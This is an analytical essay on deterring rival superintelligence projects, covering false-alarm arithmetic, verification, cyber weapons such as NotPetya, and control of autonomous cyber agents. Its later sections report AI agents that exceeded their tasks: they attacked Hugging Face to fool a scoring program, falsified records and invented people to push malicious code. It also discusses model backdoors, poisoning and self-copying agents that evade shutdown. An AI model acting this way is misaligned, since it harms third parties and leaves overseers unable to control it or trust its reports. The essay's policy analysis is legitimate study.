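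The United States and China also can't see each other equally well. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on the most advanced models, many with lax security, which gives Chinese intelligence a lot to watch and many ways in. Chinese companies publish more of their models, but he thinks their laboratories are harder to infiltrate. If he is right, the United States is more likely to miss a Chinese recursion than China is to miss an American one. But according to Oscar Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, many influential people in China doubt that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence, so they could receive accurate reports and not see their importance.

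### False alarms

Suppose an intelligence service suspects a number of projects of having crossed the line, and 5 per cent of them really have. The service detects 80 per cent of these but also wrongly flags 10 per cent of the rest. For every 1,000 suspected projects, the results are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Crossed the line (50) | 40 | 10 |
| Did not cross it (950) | 95 | 855 |

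The service flags 135 projects, of which 40 have crossed the line, so the chance that a flagged project has crossed it is 40 / 135, or about 0.30. A government that attacked every flagged project would be wrong about seven times in ten. The service is reasonably accurate, but innocent projects outnumber guilty ones by 19 to 1, so even a small error rate can produce more false alarms than correct ones.

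Catching more of the guilty projects barely helps. If the service detected all 50, the chance that a flagged project has crossed the line would rise only to 0.34. Reducing the rate of false alarms from 10 per cent to 1 per cent would raise it to 0.81. With a second source that is equally accurate and makes its mistakes independently, the chance would be 0.77 for a project that both sources flag. But independent sources are hard to find. An analyst who notices a new power line and a spy who hears about new chips may both have been misled by the same harmless cloud-computing project.

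A government will probably assess the same few suspected projects repeatedly. False alarms then accumulate much as they would across 1,000 projects, which is more than any government will face. If a compliant project has a 10 per cent chance of causing a false alarm each month, independently of other months, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72 per cent.

False alarms also weaken the threat, because they leave the rival less to gain by complying. In the earlier example, the rival gains 10 by acting and loses 40 if sabotaged. Suppose the threatener strikes whenever its service flags a project, and half its strikes succeed. The chance of sabotage is then 0.40 if the rival acts and 0.05 if it complies. Acting therefore adds an expected loss of 14, which exceeds the gain of 10, so the threat deters. If the threatener waits for both sources to agree, the two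 chances fall to 0.32 and 0.005. The added expected loss falls to 12.6, which is still enough to deter, and the threatener attacks about a tenth as many innocent projects. Waiting for confirmation therefore weakens deterrence only slightly, as long as there is time for it.

### How much warning would there be?

Abecassis writes that a recursion might go too fast for anyone to identify it and respond, and that a state that waits for automated researchers to start work is waiting until the last possible moment. Hendrycks and Khoja take him to mean that a recursion would last days to weeks. They reply that most projections put the time from the start of a recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which would leave rivals plenty of time to disrupt it.

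The threatener must act in the part of that time that remains after it notices the recursion. Suppose it takes six weeks to notice, four to confirm and two to decide. It then escalates in three steps, from covert sabotage to missiles, and gives the rival four weeks to back down at each. The whole process takes 24 weeks. A recursion that lasts a year leaves 28 weeks to spare, one that lasts six months leaves two, and one that lasts three weeks ends before the threatener notices it. A threatener with less time would have to skip the milder steps, even though they make the threat less dangerous.

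The evidence from 2026 partly supports Hendrycks and Khoja. Claude's share of the work rose over months, and METR could measure the resulting speed-up while humans were still in charge, so there may be a good deal of warning before a recursion starts. METR also saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in this finding. This evidence doesn't show how long the final, fully automated stage would last, because nobody has reached it.

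Hendrycks and Khoja also suggest drawing red lines earlier, with wider safety margins. Abecassis would go further and forbid the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, which outsiders can see much more easily. An earlier line gives more warning but also forbids more. For example, a model that is better at programming is a useful product but also a better AI researcher, so a rule against better AI researchers would ban the product too. Drawing the line so early would remove much of the permitted programme that made compliance attractive in the earlier calculation, so the rival would have to think sabotage more likely before it gave up. Testing a model when its training ends is not a full solution either, because developers can make a finished model considerably more capable by giving it better tools.

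Hendrycks and Khoja also note, in defence of imprecise red lines, that courts enforce laws containing words such as "reasonable", and they think talks between governments could gradually clarify what each would tolerate. If the talks failed, a state could use a mild attack to show its rival that it had gone too far. They accept that "AGI" would be too vague a red line. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO territory. Nobody has said exactly what would cause NATO to shoot one down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that NATO never would.

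These examples make it plausible that a vague line can restrain a rival, but they don't help the threatening state decide when to strike. A government that keeps its red line vague in public still needs to know in private whether the rival has crossed it, which is easier for NATO commanders, who can see the aircraft. A vague line also makes compliance less safe for the rival, which can't be sure it hasn't crossed it.

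### Why uncertainty may lead to an early strike

A government with an unconfirmed warning can strike or wait. Suppose a strike would bring a loss of 30 from retaliation and reduced trade, whether or not the target is guilty, and would stop a guilty project 70 per cent of the time. If the rival's success would mean a loss of 100, striking a project with a 30 per cent chance of guilt would prevent an average loss of 0.3 × 0.7 × 100, or 21. That is less than the loss of 30 from striking, so the government should wait for a second source.

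If the rival's success would mean a loss of 300, an immediate strike prevents an average loss of about 62 and leaves the government with a net gain of 32. Waiting for the second source gains more, about 41 on average, because the government would then spare most innocent projects. But this assumes that a guilty project stays within reach during the wait. If it has more than about a 17 per cent chance of getting out of reach, striking at once is better, even though the target is probably innocent.

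The rival can make the same calculation. Arnold describes a spiral in which each side expects the other to attack if it believes a breakthrough is close, and so considers attacking first.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but they attribute the danger to the AI race rather than to their proposal, MAIM. They expect that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or copying its rivals' work. A frightened government could attack without having heard of MAIM, but MAIM relies on governments being able to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary one, so poor visibility is a problem for the proposal too.

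In separate chapters of Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist Sarah Kreps and Brundage disagree about whether faster progress would make an early strike more likely. Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which nobody knows how close anyone is to AGI. She compares it with 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union understood each other poorly and went through crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Full AGI is 15 to 30 years away on her assumptions, and she would rather states got there quickly and in view of one another. Brundage thinks speed is the danger. He predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. He writes that the superpowers had years to develop ideas about deterrence and ways of talking to each other, whereas AI could change the strategic situation within weeks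 or months.

The calculations above give some support to both Kreps and Brundage. With a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm each month, a compliant project has a 0.72 chance of causing at least one in a year but only a 0.27 chance in three months, so shortening the project favours Kreps. But faster progress also makes a guilty project more likely to get out of reach while the government waits for confirmation, which favours Brundage. Kreps's case depends on states being able to follow one another's progress through published tests and computing power use. In late 2026, progress had sped up but states had little of that visibility. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's judgement that even Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration. For now, Brundage's worry seems more pressing.

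### What could verification confirm?

Verification, meaning agreed ways for states to check on one another, could reduce false alarms and give more warning. Hendrycks and his co-authors have proposed measures such as checking where chips are and using AI to help inspect data centres.

A chip's location is the simplest thing to check. One method is to send the chip a signal that only it can answer and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within four milliseconds must be within 600 kilometres of the sender. Enough such checks from different places could show that a chip had not been secretly moved to another country. Location checks would be useful for a red line about how many chips a state may gather in one place, but not for one about automated research, because they would not show what the chips were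 doing.

Human inspectors could learn much more. METR's work at Anthropic suggests that in 2026 they might confirm roughly how fast a company's models are improving, whether more computing power explains the improvement, and whether humans still direct the research. But the inspection took 11 weeks, and at least one new internal model finished training during that time, going by the dates in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was also studying one willing company at known sites, while inspectors from a rival state would have to consider laboratories they didn't know existed.

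An AI inspector could read all of a developer's records and tell the other side only whether the developer had broken the rule. Anthropic's index is a modest step in this direction. It used AI models to turn internal records into a single percentage, but the models belonged to Anthropic, the company being measured. A rival would want an inspector it trusted, and the developer would fear that the rival had given that inspector a backdoor or a secret loyalty. Arnold objects that good enough inspectors may not exist until the dangerous thresholds have already been crossed.

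Another possibility is to build the checks into the hardware. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses devices that could help states assure one another that their AI projects would not upset the balance of power, or at least would not undermine anyone's nuclear deterrent. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) cautions that technical problems have to be solved before countries can show each other that their AI systems have particular properties.

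Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in Kreps and colleagues, are sceptical of traditional arms control for AI because civilian and military systems are often identical, so inspecting them would expose commercial and military secrets. They propose that leading states and companies agree to make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, for example by running it on distinct hardware. This might prevent some attacks on harmless civilian projects, but it would do less to reveal a recursion, which could take place entirely inside a civilian company.

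States also have to agree to verification. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. A state could avoid this problem by threatening something else, such as assets unrelated to AI, but he expects states to resist that kind of blackmail.

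### Openness and the saboteur's target list

Inspections can also help a rival plan sabotage by revealing where the chips are, how they are cooled, who approves the training data and which tests would catch a poisoned model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers the risk of espionage unacceptably high if an adversary joined a shared AI project. Companies already worry about much milder disclosures. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and McCandlish explained that publishing what drove the speed-up could give others "a roadmap" for going faster.

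Supporters of MAIM consider some of this exposure desirable because they want projects to remain vulnerable. Delaney says their view would imply stopping short of the strongest computer security so that rivals can see what is going on. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* points out that the acceptable range is narrow, since security would have to be strong enough to keep terrorists and other non-state groups from stealing a model, but weak enough for a rival state to watch the project and sabotage it.

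Whether a developer should accept inspections depends on how the rival would use what it learns. Suppose inspections reduce the false-alarm rate from 10 per cent to 1 per cent but raise the chance that a strike succeeds from 50 per cent to 90 per cent. If the rival strikes only when it has evidence of a violation, a compliant project's chance of being sabotaged falls from 5 per cent to about 1 per cent. But if the rival also wants to slow down a compliant competitor, inspections nearly double the chance that its strike succeeds.

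Remote checks that reveal very little could reduce this risk. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* takes as a model the START treaties between the United States and Russia, with specially built equipment that protects each side's secrets. It also suggests cryptographic methods that could prove a claim about an AI project without revealing anything else. A saboteur would learn much less from a yes-or-no answer than from a tour of the building. But a state that receives only such answers has to trust that the equipment checks the right thing and that the rival has no second project without the equipment.

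## Can the threatener keep control of the weapon?

A government can judge its rival correctly and decide not to strike, yet still harm it, whether or not the rival complied. Malicious code may spread past its target. Someone may steal it, or a hired group may use it without permission. An old foothold may cause damage years after the government that planted it lost interest. An AI agent may also act without orders.

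### How much loss of control can a threat survive?

In the earlier condition for deterrence, q was the chance of sabotage if the rival acts and r the chance if it refrains. Now let s be the chance that the weapon harms the rival by accident, whatever the rival does. Such accidents raise r more than q, because a rival that already expects deliberate sabotage has less to lose from an accident. The gap between q and r shrinks in proportion, and the threat deters only if

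(1 − s) × (q − r) × L > B

The rival that gains 10 by acting and loses 40 if sabotaged puts q at 0.5 and r at 0.05. Without accidents, acting adds an expected loss of 18. With accidents, the threat still deters as long as s is below about 0.44, which is a high tolerance for error. If the threat is weaker and q is only 0.35, the added loss is 12, and an s of about 0.17 is enough to cancel the threat.

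Poor control also makes the threatener less willing to strike, which may matter more. In the same example, the rival sees a 0.8 chance that the threatener decides to strike once it notices the forbidden act. If the rival lowers this to 0.5 because it thinks the threatener fears damage to its own companies, the added loss falls to 10.6, which barely deters. A one-in-ten risk of accident would then bring it below 10.

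Schelling pointed out that a danger nobody fully controls can make a threat more believable, because the threatener doesn't have to choose the disaster deliberately. But the danger has to grow when the rival misbehaves and subside when the rival stops. A weapon that may go off at any time, whatever the rival does, gives the rival no reason to stop.

### NotPetya

The costliest known example of a state cyber weapon spreading past its target began on 27 June 2017. According to *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020), a study of the attack's economic effects, Russian military intelligence wanted to paralyse the computers of Ukrainian banks, companies and government offices. Its hackers got in through M.E.Doc, accounting software that firms across Ukraine used for tax reporting.

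From there the malware, which became known as NotPetya, spread without human help. It used a leaked American hacking tool to enter computers that lacked a recent Microsoft patch. It then used passwords collected from those machines to enter patched ones. It looked like ransomware, but its makers had no system for tracking the codes that would unlock a victim's files, so paying was useless.

The NotPetya malware spread to multinational companies through their Ukrainian subsidiaries. The Danish shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days, and workers at its terminals in New York and New Jersey switched to paper. The drug company Merck could not fill some vaccine orders. Heritage Valley, a hospital group in Pennsylvania, lost its main systems for cardiology, radiology and surgery for about a week, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian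 GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment*.

Estimates of the losses count different things:

| Estimated loss | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly $1 billion | Three victims named in American criminal charges | U.S. Department of Justice |
| About $1.8 billion | Eight large listed companies outside Ukraine and Russia, adding up their reported costs | Crosignani and colleagues |
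| $7.3 billion | Those companies' customers around the world | Crosignani and colleagues |
| Up to $10 billion | The whole world | CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site |

All of these figures are uncertain. Roland (2020) reported in *Biggest cyberattack ever caused $15 billion loss to customers* that the first version of the study by Crosignani and colleagues put the customers' losses at about twice the later figure. The security company ESET estimated that 80 per cent of the damage fell in Ukraine, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). If the worldwide cost was $10 billion, the damage outside Ukraine was $2 billion. The eight companies reported close to that much themselves, which leaves almost nothing for their customers' losses. The true total could be much higher than $10 billion if it includes losses passed along supply chains.

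Britain and the United States took almost eight months to publicly accuse Russia of the NotPetya attack. On 15 February 2018 Britain's Foreign Office blamed the Russian military, which British technical experts considered almost certainly responsible. The White House agreed within hours. Australia's foreign ministry also blamed Russia in a statement, *Australia attributes NotPetya malware to Russia*. In October 2020 an American grand jury charged six Russian intelligence officers over NotPetya and other attacks. Russia has denied responsibility, and no court has tested the charges.

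It is less clear whether Russia lost control of the malware or didn't care how far it spread. The Foreign Office blamed the spread on its "indiscriminate design". Anyone who attacked through Ukraine's tax software could have foreseen that foreign companies would suffer, and Moscow may even have wanted to frighten them away from Ukraine. But the malware also hit businesses in Russia, which suggests that it spread further than its makers wanted. If the attack was meant as a warning to foreign companies, nobody told them how to avoid the next one.

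### The leak of American hacking tools

EternalBlue, the tool that helped NotPetya spread, came from the US National Security Agency. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it in April 2017. In May the WannaCry worm used it to lock computers around the world, an attack the United States later blamed on North Korea. NotPetya followed in June, so within three months of the leak two of America's adversaries had apparently used an American weapon.

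The hackers behind NotPetya used the leaked tool partly against Americans. Of the $1.8 billion in losses that Crosignani and colleagues list, about $1.3 billion fell on four American companies: Merck, FedEx, Mondelez and Nuance. The leak doesn't explain all of this, since NotPetya also relied on a password-stealing tool that hackers already had. Still, an agency that keeps a flaw secret to threaten a rival also leaves its own country's computers open to anyone who steals the secret.

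By the time NotPetya appeared, EternalBlue had been published and Microsoft had issued a patch, but many companies had reportedly put off updates for fear of disrupting their software. A published tool can therefore lose most of its value to its original owner against a well-run military network, yet remain quite dangerous to hospitals and shipping companies now that anyone can use it.

Deterrence makes theft more likely because the state has to keep its weapon ready for as long as it wants the threat to last. If an arsenal has a 3 per cent chance of leaking each year, it has about a 26 per cent chance of leaking within ten years. A rival attacked with a stolen tool may also recognise the code and blame the state that wrote it.

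### Hired groups and old footholds

A state may give a weapon to criminals or volunteer hackers so that it can deny involvement. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, warn that such groups may lack the discipline and technical oversight to prevent misuse or accidental spread. Limiting the orders and payments that pass between a government and a hired group makes the group harder to trace to the government, but also harder for the government to restrain. Pauly advises a threatener to show that it controls anyone who might spoil the bargain, which is very hard for a state that wants deniability because showing control means admitting the connection.

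Suppose a government tells a rival that the attacks will stop, and then a group it has armed attacks again. The rival cannot tell from the attack whether the government lied or the group disobeyed.

Old footholds are a more speculative danger. Some of Volt Typhoon's were at least five years old. In that time, a utility replaces equipment and updates software, and the people who planted the code move to other jobs. Code written to run undetected on an old controller might crash a new one, or an engineer might set it off while trying to remove it. This is an inference from how networks age. Direct evidence may be hard to find, because an accident caused by a forgotten foothold would probably look like an ordinary fault and might never be publicly reported.

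### What it costs to limit the damage

A careful state can design its weapon to prevent many of these accidents, but the limits generally make it less useful.

| Limit on the weapon | Accident that it helps to prevent | Cost to the threatener |
|---|---|---|
| It checks for one exact target before doing damage | Damage to bystanders | It needs detailed intelligence and may fail if the target changes its equipment |
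| It cannot spread by itself | Infection of other networks | Operators have to reach each system themselves, and may not reach isolated ones |
| It stops working after a set date | Harm from forgotten code | The threat lapses unless operators get back in |
| It waits for a final order | Premature damage | Defenders can find, trace or cut the link that carries the order |
| It has an off switch | Damage that continues after the owner wants it to end | Anyone who finds the switch can use it |

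Stuxnet had an end date and checked for its target. It spread much too far, but the check kept it from doing almost any physical damage outside Natanz, so this safeguard can work well even when a worm spreads beyond its target. NotPetya's makers apparently made no comparable effort to limit its damage.

A state that builds a reliable way to recall its weapon also gives its rival a way to disarm it. A British researcher slowed the WannaCry worm, for example, by registering a web address that its code looked for before doing damage. To prove to the rival that it can recall the weapon, the state would have to reveal how the recall mechanism works, which brings back the cyber commitment problem.

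A threatener may have to give up some deterrence for better control. Suppose that safety limits remove all risk of accident but lower the chance of a successful strike from 0.7 to 0.5. In the running example, acting then adds 12.4 to the rival's expected loss. Without the limits, acting adds 18 × (1 − s), which is larger unless s is above about 0.3. A state concerned only with deterring this rival might therefore choose the weapon without limits. The better reasons for limits are the risks to bystanders, allies and the state's own companies.

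### Could a state recall an autonomous cyber agent?

Unlike NotPetya, which followed fixed instructions, an autonomous cyber agent could choose its own route to a target and change its methods when blocked. Dubber and Lazar argue that military agents of this kind could cause a catastrophe even if they were far from superintelligent.

Dubber and Lazar argue that governments would probably build agents to threaten electricity, fuel and water supplies, since states already make such threats for the leverage that civilian disruption gives them. An agent could also serve as a "dead hand" that retaliates if its government is destroyed or cut off from the network, which they think would appeal to smaller powers that can't afford nuclear weapons. A competition to field agents first would then leave little time for testing. Losing control of a dead hand would be particularly bad because it is designed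 to keep working when its owner can't send orders.

A threatener may find it harder to keep control of an AI agent that can copy itself. A military drone that escapes its operators soon runs out of fuel and ammunition, but software needs neither. A single copy in one data centre is easy to shut down, but an agent with copies in many countries could lose most of them and make new ones from the rest. It might also split a single model among many machines and keep spare copies of each part. One surviving copy might be enough to start again, so a search might have to find them all. If there are 200 copies and the search has an independent 98 per cent chance of finding each one, the chance of finding them all is 0.98²⁰⁰, or less than 2 per cent.

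The evidence for these steps is very uneven.

| Step in the argument | How well established it is |
|---|---|
| AI can do most of the work in a cyber operation | Shown in real operations, though with people directing them |
| Agents sometimes exceed their instructions | Shown in tests in 2026 |
| States will deploy agents with little supervision | Inferred from their motives. In 2025 Dubber and Lazar knew of no public evidence of a fully autonomous military agent in use |
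| An agent can run reliably while spread over many unreliable machines | Conjectured. Dubber and Lazar call the obstacles engineering problems and expect a solution within a few years |
| Nobody could find and remove every copy | Conjectured, with no real case to judge by |

The best public example of a state using such agents is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a group probably backed by China. AI agents carried out an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work against about 30 targets, but people chose the targets, and nothing suggests that the agents escaped human control.

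Dubber and Lazar answer the objection that agents are too unreliable by pointing to WannaCry and NotPetya, which together did more than $14 billion of damage even though they could not adapt. This is good evidence that an unreliable agent could do damage, but weak evidence that the threatener could recall it. The worms were also a few hundred kilobytes long and could run on any office computer, while a capable AI model needs much more memory and usually specialised chips, so there are far fewer places to hide it. Dubber and Lazar suggest that an agent could put full copies only on idle, powerful machines and leave tiny programs elsewhere. That would make it harder to notice, but defenders who knew what to look for could start with the powerful machines.

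An agent without an owner would also have to keep its servers running, coordinate its copies, obtain money and computing power, avoid detection and adapt to new defences. Early agents are unlikely to manage all of this for long. Better ones might, and it could be hard to tell in advance when they would be good enough.

A state that wants to hide its role has a reason to make the weapon harder to recall. Human operators who rent the servers, repair lost connections and approve each step leave evidence that investigators can follow, so the state may let an AI agent do these jobs instead. If the agent's model runs on the state's own computers, the state can stop it by switching them off, but the traffic may lead investigators back to the state. If the model runs inside the rival's network, the evidence is weaker, but the state has less control over the model.

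### What agents did in the tests of 2026

Two incidents in July 2026 provide the first detailed evidence of what capable cyber agents do when nobody is watching closely.

OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws, and had unintentionally given many of them impossible tasks. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, the model-sharing company. They were mainly looking for clues about how to fool the program that scored their tests, and their written reasoning showed they recognised that the attack was outside their task.

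The way the behaviour spread is probably the most worrying finding for anyone who hopes to command such agents. METR looked at 533 agents that had been using the shared message board before the attack, and over 90 per cent of them quickly took part. One agent's discovery drew in hundreds of others within hours, so the agents did not fail separately. A commander who accepted a 1 per cent chance that any one agent would disobey, expecting about ten failures among 1,000 agents, could therefore face many more.

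The agents also interfered with the records of their own actions. About 7 per cent of the transcripts that METR examined contained false entries, all apparently small tests. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, adds in a summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that the agents were trying to fool the scoring program and rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. Even so, a government could not take similar records at face value as evidence of what its weapon had done.

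Most of the activity came from an internal model that OpenAI described as highly persistent, a quality a military buyer might well ask for. The attack faded after many agents' runs ended on 12 July, and Hugging Face cut off access the next day. METR doesn't know why the runs ended together. The episode is mildly reassuring about whether a threatener could call off such a weapon, since the agents seem to have depended on runs that somebody could end.

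METR's account has limits. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they considered often unreliable. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could remove confidential information, although METR says that every important redaction was mentioned.

The other incident took place at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cyber exercise with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent invented several people to persuade the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but noted that in several cases only human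 vigilance had prevented it.

AISI contained the incident within about an hour of noticing it, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. One agent had also left accounts and instructions in public places, and later agents found and used them, so its influence continued after its run ended. This is a modest but real example of why recall may be incomplete even when no copy of the agent survives.

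The figure of 10 in 122 should not be read as an 8 per cent failure rate for cyber agents, because the cases were connected and most came from one line of activity. AISI had also deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. It had not told the agents to avoid real people, and some had faulty instructions that made the task look impossible by legitimate means. However, agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had what they needed. AISI can't yet say how far the agents believed the situation was fictional.

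The problem is wider than these two tests. METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

Developers and evaluators were testing the agents in these incidents, and nobody has published comparable evidence about state weapons under military command. A state might keep better control if it set explicit limits, used fewer agents and had officers watch in real time. But it might also do worse, because it would train its agents to attack, hide and keep going, and secrecy would shut out the independent investigators who made these failures known. The incidents make it plausible that a military agent would exceed its orders, but they can't be used to estimate how often.

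They do suggest what the failure might look like. In both cases the agents were still pursuing the task people had given them, but they broke limits that people had assumed or failed to enforce. A military agent ordered to disrupt one AI laboratory might do so by attacking a software supplier that also serves hospitals. The victims would see this as an attack on hospitals, even if the agent's owner considered it an unauthorised shortcut.

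### Can a state withdraw a flaw from a rival's AI model?

A flaw planted in an AI model may be even harder to control, because models are easy to copy and developers build new ones from old ones. There is no public case of a state losing control of such a flaw, so most of what follows is inference from the poisoning experiments described earlier and from the history of leaked tools.

The first problem is that a backdoor usually works for anyone who gives the signal, such as by typing a certain phrase. A spy could steal the phrase, an official could leak it, or a researcher could find it while testing the model. An innocent user might also type it by chance if it was part of an ordinary request, like the most effective signal in the experiment by Hu and colleagues. Nobody would guess a long, random string, but unusual strings were less reliable in that experiment, and a rival that recorded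 its model's inputs could copy the string after its first use.

A secret loyalty has no activation signal that someone else could steal. But every copy of the model would carry the loyalty and might act on it without an order, so whoever planted it would have even less control over when and where the damage happened.

Copies of a sabotaged model could also reach the saboteur's own country and its allies. Chinese companies publish many of their models for anyone to download and adapt. If American intelligence planted a flaw in one, an American hospital or an allied ministry might later install it. Further training on clean data might not remove the flaw. The American government could warn its own companies to avoid the model, but a sudden unexplained warning would show the Chinese developer which model to inspect.

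Poisoning the public web is even harder to control. NotPetya's makers at least chose software used mainly in Ukraine, whereas AI developers everywhere collect text from the same websites. Suppose poisoned pages have a 0.4 chance of affecting each of five developers' models, independently, and only one of the five is the target. The chance of affecting at least one of the other four is 1 − 0.6⁴, or 0.87, more than twice the chance of affecting the target. Some of those four might be in the attacker's own country.

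The state that planted the pages could delete them, but copies would remain in training sets, and models already trained on them would still be affected. It has no way to disable the flaw itself and may not even know which models have it. It could tell the rival about the flaw, but it would have to confess to sabotage and reveal its method. The rival would also have to take the saboteur's word for it before retraining an expensive model.

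Even if the two governments reach a bargain, the rival keeps it, and the threatener decides never to use its backdoor, the flaw remains. If a criminal finds the signal a year later and shuts down the rival's systems, the rival will have good reason to think the threatener has broken its word.

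## Can the threatener keep control of the crisis?

An attack can work as the attacker intended and still start a conflict that neither government wanted, because the victim decides how to interpret it and how to respond.

### How an intrusion looks to the victim

In *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017), Ben Buchanan based a theory of escalation on how hard it is to tell spying from preparation for an attack. He adapted the security dilemma, an idea from international relations in which the steps a state takes for its own safety make its rivals feel less safe.

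Getting into a well-defended network can take months, so a state that might want access in a crisis has to break in long before. Some of these intrusions are defensive. According to documents that Edward Snowden leaked, the US National Security Agency entered the computers of Chinese hackers to learn what they would attack next. If China had discovered this, it would have seen a rival inside the systems of its own cyber forces and might have entered more American networks as a precaution. Each side could have kept breaking into the other's networks without planning any attack.

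When an intrusion is discovered, engineers usually just remove the intruder, and governments tolerate a lot of spying. A crisis can change that even if the intruder does nothing new. Suppose an attack through a foothold would do the victim 200 units of damage, and disabling the intruder's servers first would provoke retaliation that does 40. In quiet times the victim puts the chance of an attack at 5 per cent, so the expected damage is 10 and it leaves the servers alone. During a confrontation over Taiwan, it might raise its estimate to 30 per cent. The expected damage would then be 60, and disabling the servers would look worthwhile.

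This problem is awkward for MAIM because Hendrycks and colleagues' escalation ladder begins with espionage. A state has to spy on a rival's AI project to know whether the project has crossed a red line. But a spy could also sabotage a training run, so a developer that finds one will probably hide more of its work. The spying state then sees less and has more reason to fear the worst.

### Public threats and uninvited responses

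A leader who makes a threat in public may find it hard to abandon because, as James Fearon argued in 1994, voters and political rivals punish leaders who back down from public threats. Suppose the harm to a leader would be 15 from carrying out a threat, 5 from backing down if the threat was private, and 25 from backing down if it was public. He would drop the private threat and carry out the public one. If the other state's leader has also promised in public not to yield, neither can back down without heavy punishment at home.

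But leaders can find ways to avoid carrying out a threat. In 2012 Barack Obama called the use of chemical weapons in Syria a red line. After a sarin attack near Damascus the next year, he prepared air strikes, then accepted a Russian-backed deal for Syria to give up its declared chemical weapons.

Secrecy can make it easier for governments to get out of a crisis. In *Secret Wars* (2018), Austin Carson describes how Soviet pilots fought American pilots during the Korean War. American officials knew, but kept quiet partly because they feared public pressure for a wider war. Two governments might likewise keep quiet about covert sabotage of an AI project if only they knew about it.

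The governments involved probably wouldn't be the only ones who knew about an attack. Private companies run the leading American AI projects, and security companies have repeatedly published their findings about cyber operations, as Symantec did with Stuxnet and Microsoft did with Volt Typhoon. An attack might therefore become public even if the president wanted to overlook it.

A company might also strike back. After hackers in China broke into Google in 2009, Google's engineers reportedly broke into a computer in Taiwan that they suspected was the source. American law generally forbids such retaliation, but an AI company that had just lost a training run would have a strong motive and, by 2026, agents capable of breaking into other organisations. The rival would have to judge whether the American government had approved the response.

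Allies also make a crisis harder to control. Gartzke and Lindsay mention an Israeli wargame about a regional conflict in which the United States and Russia nearly clashed. One participant remarked how quickly a local cyber incident could turn into fighting when leaders were unprepared. The danger in that game came from states that had armed forces nearby and were willing to use them, and the cyber incident only brought those states into contact.

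### Pressure by shared risk

A leader who threatens to start a nuclear war over a modest dispute is hard to believe, since he would be choosing his own country's ruin. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling proposed a different kind of threat, "the threat that leaves something to chance". The leader takes a step that might lead to disaster through an accident, a misunderstanding or an officer's panic. Both sides are then in danger until one gives way.

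In *Arms and Influence*, Schelling describes two climbers roped together near the edge of a cliff. One can frighten the other by moving towards the edge, where the ground is loose and either might slip. He doesn't have to convince the other climber that he would jump.

Small risks add up quickly in a crisis. If each step carries an independent 3 per cent chance of disaster, the chance over ten steps is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26 per cent. If the leaders have misjudged the danger and the chance at each step is 6 per cent, the total is about 46 per cent.

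Two sides can reach a 26 per cent risk of disaster step by step, even though neither would normally accept it at the start. Suppose each side would lose 500 in a disaster and gain 40 by winning the dispute. The expected loss from all ten steps is about 131, far more than the possible gain. But a leader who has taken nine steps cannot undo the risk he has already run. The tenth step adds an expected loss of only 15, so he should take it if he sees more than a 37.5 per cent chance that it will make the rival yield. The rival's leader can make the same calculation about his own next step.

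This method works only on a rival who knows about the danger. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. The submarine carried a nuclear torpedo, and by some accounts its captain considered firing it. The American commanders didn't know about the torpedo, so the risk of nuclear war it created put no pressure on them.

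Hidden code in a command network can create the same sort of unnoticed danger.

### A secret hold on nuclear command

Gartzke and Lindsay apply this problem to the systems that detect a nuclear attack, carry a leader's orders and launch the weapons. In 1979 a task group of the US Strategic Air Command called the warning and communications systems "fragile", and a 2015 audit still found gaps. The North American air defence command also received false warnings from faulty components and from a training tape that someone had mistakenly loaded into a live system.

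Gartzke and Lindsay reason that if such failures can happen by accident, it must be technically possible to cause them on purpose. An attacker would still need good intelligence and would have to avoid detection. American operators caught their false warnings in time, but newer nuclear powers, such as North Korea, may be easier targets.

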